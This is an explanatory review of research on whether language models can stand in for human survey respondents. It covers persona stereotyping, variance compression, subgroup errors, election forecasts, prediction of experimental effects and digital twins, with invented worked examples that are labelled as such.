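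A low exaggeration score doesn't rule out stereotypes. Women had some of the lowest scores, yet the "woman" persona, when given no topic, wrote a happy review of a vacuum cleaner. The method also compares GPT-4 only with itself, so it doesn't measure how far a persona is from real people. Cheng and colleagues argue that caricatures spread stereotypes and make groups look uniform, and note that propagandists have used caricatures to justify slavery and war.

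According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in models' answers. Flattening can produce this gap by shrinking the differences within political groups, even if the groups move no further apart. For example, if differences between groups contribute 1 unit of variance and differences within them contribute 9, politics explains 10%. If a model gets the group averages exactly right but cuts the variance within groups from 9 to 0.5, politics explains 1/1.5, or 67%.

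### Unusual combinations

Real people often hold views that are rare in their group. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) calculate that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. They call a persona incongruous if belonging to its group makes its opinion less likely, as with a liberal who wants more military spending.

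One study asked seven models to write statements that a person from a given group with a given opinion would agree with. The groups were liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, and men and women, with 20 opinions for each pair. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite, and its judgments closely matched those of human judges.

| Subject | Opinion only, no group | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
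|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The figures are the percentages of statements that supported the assigned opinion. The average gap between typical and unusual combinations is 9.7 percentage points. Naming a group that didn't fit the opinion lowered the percentage, while naming one that did hardly changed it. The prompt stated the opinion outright, so the models were sometimes following the stereotype instead of the instruction.

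GPT-3.5, the most capable of the seven, had this problem only with politics, where its score fell from 100% to 83.5%, but its statements were by far the least varied. The models trained on human preferences were generally better at supporting the assigned opinion, but their statements were less varied, which fits the idea that post-training contributes to flattening.

Liu and colleagues argue that simulations like these could increase polarization by hiding how much groups overlap. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on readers.

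Newer models also struggle to combine identities. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on personas with two characteristics, such as Black and Republican. In 75–82% of cases, the model's errors were more like its errors for one characteristic alone than like the two sets of errors added together. GPT-4o mini's figure was 78%. A model that fully combined the two characteristics would score about 40% because of noise, and one that always ignored one of them would score about 84%. The models tended to drop race and religion, and telling them to consider both characteristics didn't help.

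### Labels, names and interviews

Rewording a persona prompt can reduce stereotyping, even if it can't make a model combine identities. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of prompt on five open models and 15 groups. The prompt could address the model directly ("You are..."), tell it to think of someone, or give the persona's details as interview answers. It could state the group in a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", list it under categories, as on a form, or only imply it through a name such as "Ms. Garcia".

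The researchers asked for self-descriptions and counted the words that were significantly more common for a group than for white or male personas. Typical examples were "resilience" for Black personas, "faith" for Middle Eastern personas and "vibrant" for Hispanic women. Non-binary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas had the most such words and the least varied descriptions. Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models. Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worst, and OLMo 2 7B, one of the two smallest, did best.

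The prompt's wording also affected the language of the reply. When an English prompt told Gemma 3 27B to think of a Hispanic person, 69.5% of the self-descriptions were not in English. In the interview format, all of them were in English. Lutz and colleagues connect the non-English replies to the stereotype that Hispanic Americans are permanent foreigners. More generally, they object to descriptions that reduce a person to race or gender.

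Names seem to do more than hide a persona's identity. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, names such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, though names made less difference for white personas. Fewer distinctive words could still partly reflect the model's failure to infer the identity from the name, which sometimes happened. For example, it turned a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname is associated with Black Americans, into a history enthusiast from Paris.

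Researchers who only want a wide range of ideas may not need to mention identity. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to react to imaginary products and situations. In three of the four models, personas with random details, such as a cat named George, tended to produce the widest range of responses. In the fourth, star signs and Myers-Briggs types did well. Wang and colleagues argue that using race or gender for this purpose encourages people to see group differences as fixed and inborn.

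People don't always want every sign of identity removed, though. Wang and Shi (2026) tested AI companions with racial personas in *Stereotypically Yours*. Asian male personas scored higher on submissiveness than white male personas, and in open models Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas scored higher on aggression. They also interviewed 12 users of such companions, who disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypes. Some disliked obvious racial signals but still expected a companion's replies to reflect its culture.

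## How closely do simulated samples match real surveys?

Simulated samples often come within a few percentage points of a real survey's overall result when pollsters have asked similar questions many times. They do much worse on new questions, subgroups, how widely opinions vary and which opinions go together. The strongest evidence for them comes from a different task, predicting how much a message or other treatment will change people's average answer.

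### How researchers build a silicon sample

Argyle and colleagues created the first silicon samples in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 written descriptions of thousands of people who had taken part between 2012 and 2020 in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-3 then predicted how each person had voted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that these predictions matched the real votes 90% of the time. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model trained on so much human writing has absorbed the links between people's backgrounds and their opinions, so the right description can bring out the views of a particular group.

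The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because votes are unusually easy to predict. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) notes that Argyle and colleagues' descriptions included party identification and political ideology. Someone who knows that an American is a conservative Republican can guess most of their votes without a language model. Party is a much weaker predictor of answers to many other questions.

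The usual procedure has changed little since then. For *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), Lam, Voo and Ma started with 2,012 Singaporeans who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey about religion, morality and politics. They wrote a prompt for GPT-5.4 based on each person. Each prompt began with the scenario that the year was 2020 and a researcher was visiting for a global study, then listed 14 details about the person, such as age, religion, ethnicity, education and job. The survey questions followed, with numbered options. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times, producing 60,360 simulated respondents.

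They also compared sending the whole questionnaire at once with sending the questions in small separate requests, the method used in 66 of the 75 papers they reviewed. Sending it all at once gave results that were about as close to the human ones, or slightly closer, for half the price ($302 instead of $604).

The large number of simulated respondents is misleading because running a model more often only gives a more precise estimate of what the model would answer, while each extra person a pollster interviews adds new information about the public. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, adding more simulated respondents barely improved the results.

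### How researchers score it

The simplest score is the difference between the percentages of real and simulated respondents who give a particular answer. If 46% of real respondents and 52% of simulated ones approve of something, the error is six percentage points. Verasight describes making this comparison with 1,500 real and 1,500 simulated respondents, weighting both samples the same way.

Some error is unavoidable, because two samples of real people also differ by chance. On a question that divides the public evenly, two random samples of 1,500 people differ by about 1.5 points on average. Two samples of 50 differ by about eight points, so an error that would be large for a whole survey may be due to chance in a small subgroup.

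A simulated sample can also get the average exactly right and everything else wrong. Suppose 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans rate a proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and two simulated samples are meant to reproduce their answers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation | Gap between the parties' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
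| Real people | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 | 1.41 | 0.8 |
| Simulated sample A | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Simulated sample B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

In sample A, nearly everyone is neutral, although 40% of the real respondents feel strongly. In sample B, every Democrat mildly supports the proposal and every Republican mildly opposes it, although the views of real Democrats and Republicans overlap a great deal. A politician who trusted sample A would expect voters not to care, and one who trusted sample B would expect them to divide along party lines.

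Researchers therefore also compare the spread of answers, the results for subgroups, and the way answers to different questions go together.

### Pew's test of digital twins

The Pew Research Center, which runs some of the best-known opinion polls in the United States, published a large test of the method on 30 September 2026. Its researchers built digital twins from profiles of background information and compared their answers with the results of high-quality polls. They also looked at questions about current events, at factual knowledge and expressed certainty, and at how the results changed with the AI model. They concluded that such surveys do a poor job of estimating public opinion, as Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

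*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. Sample B made similar mistakes.

Both mistakes could come from a model always picking the most likely answer, much as Llama 3.2 3B seems to have done when it made every invented person a man. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, such a model will report 100% and 0%, so a 20-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. If the groups are the same size, overall support is still 50%. If 60% of both groups support the policy, the simulated support is unanimous.

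The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Such errors can have little effect on a survey's overall result. If a group makes up 12% of the sample and the model is wrong about it by 20 points, the overall result moves by only 2.4 points, and an opposite error in another group can cancel that out.

Pew's main business is surveying real people, so it has some stake in the outcome. But academics who don't sell or run polls have found similar problems.

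### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

Simulated samples exaggerate some differences between groups and shrink others. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including health, crime, work and politics. The models answered as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Whether they exaggerated or shrank the differences depended on the topic, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most.

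The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate overall than giving every group the survey's average answer. For example, suppose 50% of all respondents and 56% of graduates support a policy. Using the average for graduates is wrong by six points. A model that estimates 66% is wrong by ten, even though it correctly predicts that graduates are more supportive. The comparison is harsh in one respect, because it uses the real survey's average, which a researcher who had replaced the survey with a model wouldn't have. But it means that giving the models details about the groups added no useful information.

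The models were also less accurate for disadvantaged groups: people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, they erased group differences in access to services and other everyday experiences while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. This may be because people write a lot about how opinions differ between such groups, but much less about differences in everyday experiences such as getting a doctor's appointment.

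The company Verasight has found large subgroup errors several times. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes the first study, in which simulated results for frequently asked political questions were within four points of the human results, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Chance probably contributed to the largest errors, because results from small groups of real people vary so much from sample to sample.

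Chance is a much weaker explanation for the errors in Verasight's later study of digital twins, where it tried to build the best simulated poll it could. Results for party groups were off by 10 to 14 points, compared with 6.6 points overall. Two human polls of 1,500 people each would typically differ by only two or three points among supporters of a main party. The study also found errors of about two points on familiar questions and up to 12.8 points on newer ones.

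Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially when simulated ones fail. But it also reported that simulated surveys did well on familiar questions, which fits the idea that models do best where their training data contains many similar polls.

Newer models don't necessarily match real surveys more closely. In an earlier Verasight test of five OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini did best. The company later tried the newer o3 and GPT-5, and both did worse.

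### Too little disagreement

The Singapore test gives the clearest recent measurement of variance compression. Lam and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's answers with those of the 2,012 real respondents on 27 questions, eight about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce or theft can be justified. The model's averages were moderately off, by about 0.4 human standard deviations. But the standard deviation of its answers was only 24% of the human figure when it answered the questions in separate requests and 23% when it saw them all together.

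The next table gives some results for the version with all the questions together. Immigration answers run from 0 to 2, with 2 the most favourable to immigration. Moral answers run from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

| Question | Average, people | Average, simulated | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration leads to social conflict (reversed) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
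| Immigration fills important jobs | 1.24 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.10 | 3.17 | 1.05 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.33 | 2.99 | 0.69 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 4.20 | 2.99 | 1.96 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |

The simulated averages for social conflict and euthanasia almost match the real ones, but the simulated respondents disagree little about either topic. Some real Singaporeans think euthanasia is never justifiable and others think it always is, while most simulated Singaporeans fall somewhere in between.

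All 60,360 simulated respondents gave the same answer on eight of the 27 questions. Seven of these were about serious wrongdoing, such as theft, bribery and terrorism, which every simulated respondent called never justifiable. Most real people condemn such acts too, but some don't, or not completely. Social desirability bias may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because the eighth question asked whether immigration gives people from poor countries a better life.

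These eight questions lower the average. On the other 19, the model kept only about a third of the spread in human answers. The exception was homosexuality, where it kept about two thirds. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model recognized it as the one moral question on which Singaporeans are openly divided.

GPT-5.4's answers were nearly unanimous even though Lam and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 1.0. At that temperature, a model that gave "never justifiable" a 70% probability would choose another answer in about three runs out of ten, so GPT-5.4 must have given almost all the probability to one answer.

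The relationships between answers to different questions were wrong as well. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, and checked whether the pairs with strong relationships in people also had strong ones in the model. When the model saw all the questions together, the correlation between the human and simulated strengths was 0.42 for immigration and 0.69 for morality. Random resamples of the real respondents gave 0.998 or higher. The model exaggerated some relationships. The strength of association between answers about casual sex and sex before marriage was 0.40 in people and 0.88 in the simulation.

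These figures leave out questions whose answers didn't vary, because a constant answer can't be related to anything. This omission makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is.

### Right percentages, wrong people

A simulated sample can match the percentages on every question and still combine the answers in ways real people rarely do. Suppose half the public prays every day, half believes that God is important, and these are mostly the same people. A simulated sample might get both figures right even though most of its respondents who pray every day don't believe that God is important.

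Kumagae and Kaneko developed a measure of this problem in October 2026. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as one point and calculated the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. For every real respondent, they found the most similar simulated one. They then took the 95th percentile of these distances, which describes the people whom the simulation represents worst, and divided it by the same figure for real people and their closest real neighbours:

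$$\text{coverage gap} = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{real}\to\text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{real}\to\text{real}}}$$

A second sample of real people scores about 1. A score of 1.3 means the distances are 30% larger than they would be with real people.

Six models answered as Americans with up to eight known characteristics, such as women in their thirties. The researchers compared the models' answers with those from two statistical methods that use no language model. One draws the answer to each question independently, using the percentages from the real survey. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlation between each pair of questions.

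| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey, United States | American National Election Studies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |
| The same models after correcting their percentages | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |

All six models did worse than the method that ignores every connection between opinions. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to the same people they used for scoring. They therefore treat these methods as reference points rather than competitors. But correcting the models' percentages gave the models similar help, and they still did much worse than the copula.

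Llama 3.3 70B and two Google models mostly produced typical people and left out the unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B instead produced some people who were unlike anyone in the real sample. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found versions of both failures at the level of social groups, which models flattened and misportrayed.

Part of the poor result comes from the setup. The prompt included at most three of a respondent's earlier answers, which makes it hard for a model to keep a character consistent over 100 questions. Including all the earlier answers narrowed the gap in all 12 combinations of model and survey, and in two it was clearly smaller than with separately drawn answers. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did very slightly better than separately drawn answers on the election survey. No setting beat the copula, and changing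 the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 made little difference.

Generating more simulated respondents narrowed the gap slowly. With 10,000 for every 100 real respondents, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while separately drawn answers had reached 1.00. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate from the trend that the models would need at least 500,000.

### Results that repeat without being accurate

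Getting the same result twice is much less reassuring when the same model answers both times than in a human survey, where the second sample consists of different people.

Steffen Jahn and colleagues compared simulated samples with human ones using a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarizes the study. They repeated the survey in three weekly waves, each with a human sample, and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. In the simplest method, they requested a batch of respondents in one prompt. In another, they generated respondents one after another, and in a third, they first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample.

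The batch method passed 59% of the checks for consistency between waves, the second method 75% and the third 86%. The human samples passed 87%, so the best simulation was almost as consistent as the human samples. But in nearly all conditions, the simulations' average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 on a scale where 1 is best. The more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency.

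Demographics and broad preferences repeated well, but opinions of particular products were less consistent, as were the relationships between answers. A food company would probably care most about the last two.

Consistency over longer periods is also doubtful, because companies replace and update their models. Verasight describes a test of an earlier version of ChatGPT in which the same prompt gave different results over three months.

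### The 2026 Senate elections

Most tests compare a model with existing surveys, whose results may have been in its training data. Verasight avoided this problem by predicting 14 competitive US Senate elections in November 2026. It fixed the predictions five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of characteristics, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

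| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The root-mean-square error gives large misses extra weight. It combines the lean that all the races share with the errors that differ from race to race, so one can separate them:

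$$\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2} \approx 6.0 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{6.4^2 - 3.8^2} \approx 5.1$$

Without the shared lean, the simulation would have been only about one point worse than the polls. It was therefore fairly good at predicting which states were more Democratic than others, but worse at predicting the parties' national support. Matching the personas to the 2024 result may have contributed to the lean, since Republicans did well that year and a model has no direct data on how many people have changed their minds since.

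Fourteen races are too few to settle which method is better, and one more correct winner is not meaningful evidence. The predictions also relied on real surveys, because Verasight used Pew's figures to set the number of Democrats and Republicans. Its commercial interest matters less here than in its other tests, because it committed to its predictions before anyone knew the results.

The simulation got the direction of most demographic differences right. Its differences between groups correlated at 0.79 with those in the CNN Voter Poll, but they were too small, whereas Pew's digital twins exaggerated such differences. This might be because Verasight, unlike Pew, used the model's probabilities, so a persona with a 60% chance of voting Democratic counted as 0.6 of a vote rather than a whole one. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. The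 model has little information to predict from when a persona has no firm party preference or past vote.

### Where the simulations do well

Simulated respondents have done better at predicting which of several products people prefer. Researchers from Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 people who had rated personal-care products in 57 surveys. The simulation reached about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys, according to *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026). The study tested stated intentions to buy rather than actual purchases, and one of its experiments showed how a convincing simulated panel could still lead a company to the wrong product.

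The best evidence comes from experiments that show different messages to different groups of people and compare their answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, uses 70 such experiments from the United States, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated representative samples of Americans reading each message. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers for two messages. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as people's forecasts.

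Simulated surveys can get the difference between two groups right even when the percentages are wrong, because an error that is the same in both groups disappears in the subtraction. Suppose 50% of people support a policy and 54% support it after reading an argument for it. A model that puts the figures at 65% and 69% is wrong by 15 points both times, but gets the 4-point effect right. Comparing averages also doesn't require the model to produce a realistic variety of people.

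The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result. On a second collection of 606 effects from 15 very large studies, the predictions were less accurate but about as good as experts'.

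GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't reveal. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would still be 1. The problem is worse for researchers who measure effects in standard deviations when simulated answers vary less than people's. An effect of 0.2 points is a small 0.2 standard deviations if people's answers have a standard deviation of 1, but a large 0.8 if the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.25. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, also warns that predicting people's responses is different from replacing the people.

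A model may be able to make such predictions without simulating anyone. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and how people judge each other. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This was a single study, so GPT-4's tiny lead over the experts is not meaningful.

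Simulated samples predict the average effect of a treatment more reliably than they predict who will respond to it. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 154 psychological experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects (average differences between conditions) but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A campaign needs only a main effect to choose the more persuasive of two leaflets, but it needs an interaction to know whether the leaflet that persuades young voters will put off older ones.

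## Can a model predict the answers of one particular person?

A language model can predict some of a person's survey answers if it has a long interview with them or many of their earlier answers. On questions about circumstances and social attitudes, this information makes its predictions clearly better than guesses from demographics. On less familiar questions, it hardly improves accuracy, although it helps the model rank people by score. When other people's answers to the same question are available, ordinary statistical methods do about as well or better.

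### How researchers build and test a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulated respondent based on data about one real person. In most studies, the researcher puts the person's interview or earlier answers into the prompt, tells the model to answer as that person, and asks questions that the person has also answered. The prompt leaves out the person's answers to these questions, so the researcher can compare them with the model's.

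The leading favourable result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours, on subjects from their childhood to their views on current issues. They then took the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of circumstances and attitudes) and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The first version of the paper used GPT-4o. The latest, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds simulations of participants based on survey answers instead of the interview, or on both.

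Such a test means little if the prompt already contains the answers, so the researchers checked all 54,694 pairings of survey items and interview questions for overlap and removed 27 items. When they built twins from survey answers, they left out the questions they were predicting, and for the Big Five they left out every item on the same trait. The interviews still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining survey items. The model could infer the answers to about four in ten, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

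### What counts as a good prediction?

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the twin gives the same answer as the person. On rating scales, some researchers instead measure how close the two answers are. Correlation across people shows whether the people who score high on a question also have twins who score high on it. Normalised accuracy takes into account that people don't always repeat their own answers:

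$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{how often the twin matches the person}}{\text{how often the person matches their own earlier answer}}$$

A set of twins can score well on the first and third measures without any information about the individuals. Suppose 100 people say whether they gave blood in the past year, and 20 say yes. Two weeks later, they are asked again, and 90 give the same answer. The table compares two invented sets of twins.

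| Twins | Correct for the 80 who said no | Correct for the 20 who said yes | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's twin says no | 80 | 0 | 80% | 89% | none |
| Twins use each person's data | 66 | 14 | 80% | 89% | 0.47 |

A blood bank looking for donors could use only the second set.

Correlation doesn't reveal whether a twin's answers are consistently too high or too low. When it is calculated across many questions for one person, a twin can also score well just by matching preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as approving of kindness more than theft.

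People's own consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a twin's accuracy either. Someone who answers yes at random 70% of the time will match their earlier answer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a twin that always predicts yes will match that answer 70% of the time. Normalised accuracy can therefore exceed 100%.

### The results of the interview study

The next table gives results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey. Normalised accuracy is accuracy divided by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The last column rescales accuracy so that always giving the most common answer scores 0% and matching people as well as they match themselves scores 100%.

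| Method | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twins, demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twins, survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twins, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twins, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

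The first version of the paper became known for a normalised accuracy of 85%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the most common answer scores 75% in this table. The last column is a better guide, and the result there is still good. An interview closes half the gap, while demographics close almost none of it.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the twins resembled the person they simulated more than they resembled a model with no personal information. Twins given only demographics matched that model 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers matched the model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

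The best twins' Big Five scores correlated at 0.86 with people's own, which is less impressive than it looks because twins given only demographics reached 0.73. These correlations seem to compare the five traits within each person, so a twin can get a higher correlation just by being more agreeable than neurotic, as most people are. The average error is easier to interpret. The best twins were off by 0.47 points on the five-point scale. Guessing the sample's average for everyone was off by 0.65, and people's own scores differed by 0.30 when they took the survey again.

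Interviews and surveys didn't help the twins predict people's choices in the economic games. Every kind of twin was off by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28.

The original preregistration, the public plan that researchers file before collecting data, did not include the survey and combined twins. Five of the authors now have a stake in companies that simulate people, but they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

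### Nineteen new studies

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) tested twins on much less familiar questions and reached a less favourable conclusion. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions on personality, thinking skills, economic choices and other subjects. They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with all of one person's earlier answers in the prompt.

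Accuracy here means closeness. A miss of one point on a seven-point scale, for example, scores 0.833.

| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using a person's more than 500 earlier answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over using demographics alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correlation improved more but remained low. (It isn't zero for the model with no personal information because participants saw different versions of some questions.) On one outcome, how little control people felt they had, the earlier answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins ranked people much better on this outcome,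 but their predictions were still almost as far from people's actual ratings as before.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes (94%). Their answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins represented.

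The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins, with an average difference of 13% of the scale, than to the real people's, with a difference of 25%. The third is representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

The fourth is ideological bias. The twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and more comfort with hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. The fifth is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions correctly and made fewer of the usual errors of judgement. One such error is the default effect, a tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. Twins showed it strongly in a famous experiment that was probably in the training data, but not in an unpublished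 experiment on the same effect.

Some of the evidence for the first two distortions is weaker than it looks. Twins that run on the same model share its tendencies, whereas a person's answers contain some randomness that no twin could predict. Even good twins might therefore give answers that are closer to each other's than to people's.

Too little spread is also partly a consequence of predicting well. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of σ, the twins' answers correlate with them at *r*, and the averages match. The predictions with the smallest average squared error then have a standard deviation of only *r*σ. Compare them with twins that vary as much as people do:

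$$\text{error with spread } r\sigma = (1 - r^2)\,\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{error with spread } \sigma = 2(1 - r)\,\sigma^2$$

If these twins' answers correlate at 0.2 with people's real answers, their average squared error is 0.96σ² with the narrow spread that minimizes it, where σ² is the variance of the real answers. Making the twins as varied as people would raise the error by two thirds, to 1.6σ². A researcher simulating a population needs that full spread, but it makes guesses about one person's answer less accurate.

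The researchers preregistered the outcomes and the use of correlation, but they added the comparisons with simpler prompts and the five distortions after seeing the data. Twins that used GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini did no better overall than those that used GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached a correlation of 0.232. An earlier version of the paper, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models.

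### Why the two studies disagree

The type of question probably matters more than the newer model in Park and colleagues' latest version. The model can't be the main reason, because the first version already reported a favourable result with GPT-4o. Much of the General Social Survey concerns work, religion, family and politics, which people discuss at length in a two-hour interview. People's earlier answers rarely reveal whether they would share a particular article. Park and colleagues also tested choices in unusual situations, using economic games, and in those their twins did no better than the average.

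The measures also differ, with some scoring closeness and others counting exact matches. On many rating scales, a moderate answer is never far from anyone's answer, so a model with no personal information can score 0.734 for closeness, which leaves little room for improvement. Exact matches are harder to get with moderate guesses.

Peng and colleagues' comparison with a statistical method suggests that their questions were hard for any method. For each of 106 outcomes, they trained boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules, on some participants' answers to the new question and then predicted everyone else's. The trees used the same background information as the twins. Even after training on 650 people, the trees' average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which used no one's answers to the new question, matched the correlation of trees trained on about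 180 people and the accuracy of trees trained on about 75.

### From one personality inventory to another

In September 2026, Lee and Wang's *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* tested digital twins on a task much closer to a personality survey. The model received one person's answers to every item of one inventory, then completed a different inventory as that person. The study used 15 inventories from Twin-2K-500, covering the Big Five, empathy, the need for uniqueness and other traits. Three open models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each completed 139 pairings of inventories for 40 people.

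The models were good at predicting which inventories are correlated. For each of 139 pairings, the researchers correlated real scores on the first inventory with simulated scores on the second, then compared the result with the correlation in the full human panel. The simulated and human correlations agreed at 0.70 to 0.73. The models got the direction of the correlation right 83–87% of the time but were often wrong about its strength.

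Predictions for individuals were much weaker. The average correlation between the simulated scores and the same people's real scores was 0.15 to 0.21, and the correlation was negative in 22 to 28 of the pairings.

Both results make sense if the models have learned how traits are related in general. Suppose empathy and need for uniqueness correlate at 0.1 in people. A model could have learned this exactly and still be unable to predict much about Anna's need for uniqueness from her empathy score, because the correlation is so weak. Most of the human correlations were small, ranging from −0.23 to 0.37 in the largest group of pairings. A prediction based only on the first inventory's total score can't be more accurate than the correlation between the two inventories allows, though individual items may contain more information. Lee and Wang didn't run an ordinary regression on the same data,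 so it's unclear how much better a model could have done.

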